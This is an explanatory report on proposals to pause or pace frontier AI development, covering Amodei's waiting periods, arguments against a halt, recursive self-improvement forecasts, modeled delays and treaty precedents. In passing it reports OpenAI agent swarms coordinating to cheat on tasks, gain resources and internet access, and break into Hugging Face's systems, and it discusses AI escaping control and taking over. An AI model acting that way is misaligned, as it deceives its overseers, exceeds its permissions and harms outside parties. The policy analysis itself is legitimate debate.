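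Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training another model and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Evaluators with enough access could find out by checking how the company used its chips before and during the delay.

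Anthropic also has money at stake. It raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay appeared. Investors may not have been reacting to the essay, but the proposed delay evidently did not scare them. Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his company was winning the race. A rule that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

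This is a good reason not to let the companies write or enforce the rules, but it has little bearing on whether the rules would make AI safer. Amodei accepts that nobody should rely on the companies to regulate themselves, because even one company defecting could put the public at risk.

### Are the measures too small?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks so. After the first essay, he compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After the second, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 would have been a better figure for the analogy than 50.

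Häggström supports this with a short calculation. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, and all progress stops during each waiting period, then waiting 14 days each time gains 84 days. He considers these assumptions generous, since there may be fewer than six generations left. Under the same assumptions, the longer waiting periods that others have proposed would gain much more time.

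| Rule | Wait per generation | Time gained over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | 14 days | 84 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | 12 to 18 months |
| AI Futures Project's suggestion | 9 months | 4.5 years |

All these gains are upper limits, because researchers would keep making progress with older models while they waited. But the objection is much stronger against Anthropic's current practice than against the law Amodei wants. A legal waiting period that worked perfectly could provide roughly the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

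Häggström answers that Anthropic should not make the longer wait depend on its competitors. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. The AI Futures Project also wants more than Amodei offers, and would pause first and negotiate afterwards.

Amodei's essays suggest a reply, which another LessWrong reader spelled out. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic stays at the front, and a 60 percent chance if Anthropic stops and less careful companies lead. Stopping would then be the better choice only if it were likely enough to persuade everyone else to stop. Even if a general halt guaranteed a good outcome, the chance of persuading them would have to be above 50 percent. If a halt raised the chance of a good outcome only to 90 percent, the chance of persuading them would have to be above two in three.

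The argument depends on invented percentages. Someone who thinks Anthropic's leadership makes little difference, or that a dramatic gesture by the leading company would move governments, will reach the opposite conclusion. The argument also supports only Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally. It is not a reason for Congress to choose 60 days over nine months.

The better reason to keep a legal wait short is that China could catch up. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. The AI Futures Project estimates the difference in capability at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from American discoveries and from training on the outputs of American models. By either estimate, a law that actually delayed American companies by 12 to 18 months could erase the American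 lead.

Amodei wants to protect that lead with stricter controls on chip exports, a ban on Chinese remote access to data centers, and better security for weights and research secrets. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies less to copy, and might even put the United States further ahead at the most dangerous levels of capability if companies used the time to stop foreign governments from stealing their models. But the group expects pacing by the United States alone to gain at most a year or so, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement.

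## The case against a halt

Opponents of a halt argue that nobody could enforce one, that it would do harm even if everyone obeyed, or that it would be the wrong way to make AI safe. Politicians and commentators often treat these as a single argument, but each depends on different facts.

Some opponents also doubt that there is much danger to prevent. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as "a hoax" after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but gave no specifics. David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI czar who still advises Trump, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. If they are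 right, a halt has drawbacks and almost no benefits. The other arguments could persuade even someone who takes the danger seriously.

### Rivals would not stop

In June, Sacks said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead by overregulating (Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In August he objected even to a licensing agency, which he called "a DMV for AI," after the state offices that license drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval, while China would accept no such constraints (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A halt would hold American companies back far more than a queue would. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive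 edge (Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

The money at stake also makes a halt harder. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those stocks. A government that agreed to a halt would hurt many voters' savings to protect them from a disaster they might never have believed in, and it would face pressure over those losses every year the halt lasted.

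Some people who worry about AI risk oppose a halt that only willing companies join. The blogger Nicholas Decker argues that safety measures take time and money, which a company can spend only if it has a lead. If the leading companies paused, he says, the others would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks (Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*). An AI company sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

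In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) criticizes people who want careful companies to stop alone and raise awareness but have no plan for what happens if the race continues. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. His fallback is for the careful companies to pause together at the last possible moment, when they could use very advanced AI for alignment research, and to stay paused for as long as their joint lead lasts. He calls this plan dangerous, but a company that had already given up its lead could not attempt it.

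These are good arguments against the United States stopping alone, but not against a treaty that also binds China. Amodei, who rejects a full stop under present conditions, says the United States should pause only if China does too. He thinks the chances of a joint pause are "very low" but that "we should try" (International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026)).

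The evidence on whether China would accept a halt is mixed. Within days of Amodei's September essay, Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American containment strategy, and European governments said halting AI was not an option (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China, but they also called for more coordination among major economies. Later that month, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. Even Xi Jinping's position contrasted with Trump's. Supporting ground rules is much easier than accepting a halt, so this is weak evidence that China would sign. But because Trump has refused to slow down,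 nobody has tested whether China would refuse.

Sacks says companies that are frightened by their own models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He suspects that they want rules that would hold back newer competitors, and that they fear lawsuits if their products enable a serious cyberattack. But his advice conflicts with his argument about China, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, just as he expects a country to. A rule that covers every company removes that problem within the United States, and a treaty would be an attempt to remove it between countries.

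The American government can already act quickly against its own companies. In June it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law, since no law dealt specifically with AI safety. However, stopping the use of two known models at home is easier than stopping secret training abroad.

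Kahn doubts that regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China. China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content, and the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material. These are reasonable answers to Sacks's complaint about a licensing agency, but they are less convincing as a defense of a halt, which would stop frontier development instead of adding conditions to it.

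### A halt would do harm

A halt could forgo enormous benefits. LessWrong user wolajacy argued in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026) that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction: "if no one builds it, everyone dies." Everyone alive today will eventually die unless medicine improves radically, and superintelligence might be the only way to achieve that in time to save them.

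This argument depends on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, so a one-year delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.7 percentage points would save about as many lives on average, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than that. At the same death rate, a fifty-year halt would have to reduce the risk by about 37 percentage points.

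The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). That estimate would justify even a fifty-year halt if it removed three-quarters of the danger. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should accept a halt of no more than about seven years, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. People who also care about future generations would accept longer delays, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

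**Lost investment.** A delay could also become permanent. wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law (the long-term trend toward cheaper computing) and rapidly growing investment. That investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, which the recent crisis around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was enough to shake. On this view, a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter," a long period in which there is little funding and only Moore's law drives progress.

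Katja Grace thinks there is a low risk that AI development would not restart for an extremely long time after a pause, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares this worry to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

Markets may also fall without a halt. The investor David Cahn wrote in November that AI stocks were already plunging because spending on data centers and equipment had become unsustainable, even as AI capabilities were jumping (*Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, 2026). This supports wolajacy's view that investment is fragile, but it also means continuing AI development would not necessarily protect that investment.

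Cheaper chips would eventually make up for some of the lost money. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, then after ten years a developer could buy today's amount of computation with about 6 percent of today's budget. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also restrict better chip designs, so this trend might slow down.

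The disagreement between wolajacy and Grace can be written as an inequality. Let *p*₀ be the risk of extinction if people build superintelligence without a halt, *p*₁ the risk if they build it after one, and *q* the chance that development never restarts. Suppose that never building it is as bad as extinction, and ignore the cost of a temporary delay. A halt is then worthwhile if:

(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*₁) > 1 − *p*₀

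If a halt would lower the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, it is worthwhile as long as the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 16 percent. If it would lower the risk from 50 percent to 25 percent, the limit is about 33 percent. Even on wolajacy's view of the stakes, the case against a halt holds only if there is a substantial chance that the halt would be permanent.

**A pause that backfires.** Critics of the 2023 open letter expected chips to keep improving while training was paused, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended and people would have less time to notice and correct mistakes. They also predicted that research would continue in secret or move to countries with weaker rules, and that the least cautious researchers would leave first. The pause would also have limited safety researchers to weak models.

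The proposals have changed since then. The draft treaty restricts chips as well as training, so it would do much more to prevent a stockpile of computing power. It also starts with the United States and China, whereas the critics assumed a realistic pause would leave out major countries. If China refused to join, the critics' warning about research moving abroad would still apply.

The alternative to a pause has also become more dangerous. The critics expected AI to improve gradually by default, so that people could use well-tested systems to help align slightly stronger ones. If recursive self-improvement has begun, as Amodei believes, gradual progress is less certain. The critics also considered GPT-4 fairly well aligned, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI's agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks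 and gain resources and internet access.

**Abuse of power.** Sacks wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute," while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." He was attacking a domestic regulator, but the concern is much greater for a worldwide halt. An authority that could stop all advanced AI development would need to inspect computing facilities everywhere and perhaps control research. If it became tyrannical, there might be no free country outside its reach to oppose it. Critics of a pause have argued that permanent global tyranny would be an existential catastrophe.

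The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft treaty offer some protection because they make it hard for either country to take over the council. The right to leave is a weaker safeguard because the exit terms are strict. The vetoes would not protect a researcher whose own government used the monitoring system to silence critics.

Scher and colleagues reply that an obedient superintelligence would concentrate power even more than a halt would. This argument is stronger for a short halt than for a long one. A short halt could focus on a few companies and large data centers, but a halt lasting decades would need limits on research or an ever-lower compute threshold, so the danger of abuse would grow with time.

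### Institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI made drug discovery much faster, for example, patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials to finish. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), the three ask researchers to study such bottlenecks and find out which ones institutions could safely remove.

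Kapoor and colleagues criticize AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome these obstacles. They say some of the industry's harshest critics make the same assumption when they treat slowing AI capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defenses centered on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand AI-related harm and recover from it, for instance because a hospital can keep treating patients when its computers fail. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so aligning models and limiting who has them would not be enough.

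Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate species, and argued that safety-critical fields adopt new technology decades after its invention. Resilience has since attracted serious money. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

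Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. If the gap persists, recursive self-improvement may be slower than many forecasts suggest.

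The main weakness of this position is that slow adoption limits what people do with AI but may not limit an AI system that acts against their wishes. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to break into its systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute also argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Go is a closed game with clear rules, so this is weak evidence of how quickly AI could gain power in the world. But a defense that works against a human-level attacker might fail against a much more capable one.

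Even ordinary adoption of AI may outpace resilience. American infrastructure operators are quickly making AI part of their core functions, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. If institutions change slowly, they will also be slow to build better defenses.

That is a reason to combine resilience with a slowdown. Kapoor and colleagues say slowing the pace of change can buy valuable time, though they oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. Sam Altman has said companies may have to pace AI development so society has time to "harden" against new capabilities. Supporters of a halt also need resilience, because existing models would remain in use and a violator might secretly build a better one.

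### Objections that conflict

Critics argue that a halt would fail because rivals could build superintelligence in secret, and that it would put the whole world under a permanent police power. These outcomes cannot both happen, because a global authority that could not stop secret projects would be too weak to be a tyranny. If it could find and stop every project, rivalry would no longer make a halt impossible. A critic can still argue that a halt would probably fail and would be dangerous if it succeeded, but cannot count the full harm of both outcomes together.

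The argument about lost investment has a similar problem. If China kept developing AI after an American halt, the technology would survive any AI winter, and fear of falling behind would probably bring American investment back. A permanent loss of progress is plausible mainly if the halt is worldwide and effective.

Slow institutions also weaken the other objections. If organizations take years to make use of a new model, a lead of six to nine months over China is worth less than Trump and Sacks suggest, except perhaps in fields where governments can use new abilities at once, such as cyberwarfare. If clinical trials are the bottleneck in medicine, pausing AI for a year might delay many cures by much less than a year. Hospitals and drug companies could spend that time learning to use the models they already have.

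An attempted halt could leave citizens with more surveillance and little extra safety if governments monitored researchers and computing at home but failed to detect secret projects abroad. To avoid this, governments could make the most intrusive powers conditional on other countries' compliance and let those powers expire if verification failed.

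## How much time is left

Nobody can measure how far away the capability threshold is, because nobody knows where it lies. Forecasters instead estimate when AI systems will be able to take over AI research or most other skilled work. Prominent forecasts from November 2026 range from 2027 to 2030. On that evidence, *T*, the time until someone crosses the threshold if nothing intervenes, is probably between about six months and four years. Some of these forecasts have moved by a year or more within a few months.

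The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could do nearly all white-collar work.

The capability threshold may not match either milestone. A system might escape control before it can run a research program, or careful confinement might keep a superhuman researcher under control for a while. But once AI systems can do all the research, they can raise capabilities past the threshold without waiting for people, so the arrival of a superhuman researcher is a sensible date to plan for.

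### Why progress could accelerate

If AI systems do AI research, better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compare the strength of these two effects, assuming that AI does all AI research and the number of chips stays fixed.

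Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers have improved by an equivalent amount. If *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, which they call a software intelligence explosion. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually slows.

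To double the software once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but twice as much research capacity is available to do it. The time per doubling changes by this factor:

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Days for each of the first five doublings | Total time for a 32-fold gain |
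|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | About 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | About 73 days |

When *r* is 3, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula fits an infinite number of them into about 81 days. Physical limits would end the process before then, but Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to lie just above human ability. Even when *r* is 0.7, the first year's gain is perhaps similar to the yearly gain of frontier systems in early 2025, which came partly from more and better chips. So AI systems that can already do all AI research could still improve a great deal without an explosion.

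Estimates of *r* come from the history of software. In image recognition, Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise these figures because the figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as better post-training and new abilities. Their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4.

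Those estimates come from years when researchers had more and more computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so if a company had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. Some past discoveries may also have depended on bigger computers that let researchers try methods at a new scale. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the number of chips stays fixed, so it is unclear whether progress would accelerate.

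There are ways to make do with fewer chips. More efficient software makes each experiment cheaper, and small experiments can sometimes predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth as much computation. Good AI researchers could also catch mistakes before an experiment started and stop it once the result was clear.

**Training time.** A new model can take months to train, even if AI designs it in a day. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each takes 75 percent as long, they would fit into eight months. Training time would delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, as long as developers could keep shortening the runs. To do that, they would have to use some of their efficiency gains to train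 faster, leaving less for making the models more capable.

Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 percent if the number of chips is fixed and nobody intervenes. But companies are buying chips as fast as they can, which makes rapid progress more likely.

### What the measurements show

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding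 Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of research work. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. AI models improve because companies use more computation and researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computation keeps growing at the same rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast for total progress to double.

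Finding better methods takes both labor and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the labor, so finding methods three times as fast takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much at the start of the acceleration and, because discoveries get harder to make, around ten times as much now. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

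On this account, the shortage of chips is already slowing the loop, since about ten times as much research labor only doubles overall progress. But the shortage has not stopped the loop, and more labor would still speed up progress.

The evidence for the doubling has several weaknesses. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR says much of the evidence it found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of it, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

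In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looks only at released models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos. The continued acceleration is visible only when unreleased models are included.

In the filing for its stock market debut, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

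In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computation and organizational investment.

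Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. The company's progress may have sped up since October, or AI may be contributing a lot without raising the overall rate, because it only makes up for discoveries getting harder. The October account deserves more weight because it is based on measurements over time. It is a good reason not to assume every company is accelerating as much as Anthropic. But the time left depends mainly on the fastest company, so steady progress at Google DeepMind would not add much to *T* if Anthropic's progress really has doubled.

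Faster coding speeds up AI research less if AI lacks the judgment to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgment on eight open-ended problems typical of frontier AI research. Each model designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent does the programming for every model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip. The paper compares the models with the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 recruited experts.

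Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure frontier models have doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But the quality of the models' final results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months, with no such acceleration. The models now reach a given score with far fewer experiments. This saves computation, which matters a great deal if chips are the bottleneck, so the result supports the view that AI can speed up research. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace the best researchers, particularly because the models don't choose which problems to solve in the test.

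### The forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. METR's report was their most important evidence. They calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's fast scenario published in 2025.

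They tried several methods of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend AI's growing contribution to software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
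| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The February date moves later if the model must also match an estimate that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May. Several of the other methods leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring, which makes their estimated dates later. But staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. The methods agree partly because they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so if its figures are misleading, several of the estimates will be wrong.

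The group's record is a reason for caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75 percent. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, reported little further change, though the group had found better methods. Their older method relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete, and nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. At that point Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. His version of the model also put the chance of at least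 a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. The group has not settled on an explanation for the miss. A forecast that moves this much in three months could easily move again in either direction.

Others have also shortened their forecasts. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months at the current pace.

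A single assumption can change these dates by more than a year. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, adapts the AI Futures Project's model to separate two kinds of research judgment. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at a large scale, which a company can check by running them. The other is judging whether a better score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check.

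If both abilities improve equally fast, this version of the model predicts TED-AI in June 2027. If the harder one improves at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029. Kapoor and colleagues see a gap between checkable and open-ended tasks, which somewhat supports the later date. Even then, according to ronbodkin, the gains compound and progress eventually accelerates.

Given these forecasts, a plan that needs three or four years to take effect has a substantial chance of being too late, and a plan that works only if superintelligence arrives in 2027 could also fail. Mowshowitz warns against relying on either kind of plan. The forecasts are too uncertain to give a government a deadline in a particular month.

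### How much time each brake would buy

Slowing down would lengthen *T*, but by less than the delays themselves. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods and training delay in Amodei's November essay. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the same group, gives a rough estimate of the effect of capping the share of computation that companies spend on making AI more capable.

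| Measure | Modeled delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15 percent cap on computation for capability research | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

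The 60-to-90-day estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. A real rule might cover only large improvements, start later or contain loopholes. The waiting-period figures are also medians of wide distributions, so the actual delay could be much shorter or longer.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately used the same model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. These results are similar to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because any fault in the model would affect both.

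The legal waiting period that Amodei proposes would cause a delay of at most 12 to 18 months, the sum of the waits over six generations of models. The modeled delay is much shorter because the model researchers use in the meantime is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hopes pacing will gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not achieve this.

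A waiting period has more effect when AI is improving quickly. Suppose researchers have to use a model that is two months old. The newest model is only about 26 percent better than theirs if AI's research ability doubles every six months, but four times as good if it doubles every month. This helps explain why the rule delays the automation of white-collar work more than it delays the automation of AI research, which comes earlier.

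Anthropic's six-week delay slows overall progress by only an estimated two or three days, because it applies to a single pre-training run and most other research continues. During those weeks, researchers can keep using existing models to find better algorithms, improve post-training and run experiments, and the delayed run can then use whatever they have discovered. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also doesn't count the value of what Anthropic does with the six weeks, such as improving the security of its weights.

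The cap on computation has a larger effect because it reduces research directly. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64 percent of its computation on making AI more capable. A 15 percent cap would cut that share by more than three-quarters. If labor and chips matter equally, as in Cotra's simple calculation, the company would find better methods about half as fast. It would also have less computation for training. Larsen and Dean still think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more lasting.

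In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) prefer applying both a compute cap and a waiting period to a company, since each works best at a different stage. They consider a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, but think the difference is small enough that governments should choose whichever is easier to introduce.

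## How quickly laws and treaties take hold

A treaty that halts AI development has to be in force before anyone crosses the capability threshold, which is probably between six months and four years away. The five treaties in the table are all possible models for an AI agreement, and each took at least five years to go from first proposal to entry into force.

| Treaty | First proposal | Signature | Entry into force | Total |
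|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 9.5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 11.4 years |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6.5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 29 years |
| Montreal Protocol | April 1983 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 5.7 years |

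Some of the starting dates are matters of judgment. The count for the test ban starts with Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru's call for a halt to nuclear testing, and the count for the Chemical Weapons Convention starts with the year disarmament negotiators in Geneva took up the subject.

For AI, the equivalent of the first ozone proposal is the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023. An AI treaty that moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, would enter into force in late 2028. But the ozone talks were much further along at this stage. By December 1986, three years and eight months after the first proposal, governments had signed a framework convention and were starting formal negotiations on the protocol. The United States and China have not begun to negotiate limits on AI training.

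### What made the fast treaties fast

Most of the years in the table passed before the leading powers wanted a deal. President Kennedy announced new test-ban talks with Britain and the Soviet Union on June 10, 1963, and the treaty took effect four months later. The INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, took effect 15 months after Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting, in February 1987, that any deal also limit American missile defenses. The Montreal Protocol took effect 25 months after formal negotiations began. If the American and Chinese governments both decided in January 2027 that they wanted a halt, it would take effect in May 2027, April 2028 or February 2029 on these three schedules.

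The test ban was quick because the negotiators left out underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to tell these tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty banned only the other tests, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory with its own instruments, and it needed just three ratifications to take effect. But underground testing went on for decades, so the treaty reduced fallout much more than it limited weapons development. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centers might also be quick to conclude, but it would not limit smaller clusters or research into better algorithms.

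The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, as long as those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Its members reported their own figures instead of admitting inspectors. They also restricted trade with outsiders, which gave other countries a reason to join. Like those chemicals, frontier AI has few producers, but the chemical companies could expect to sell substitutes for the products they gave up, while AI companies have no substitute for more capable models.

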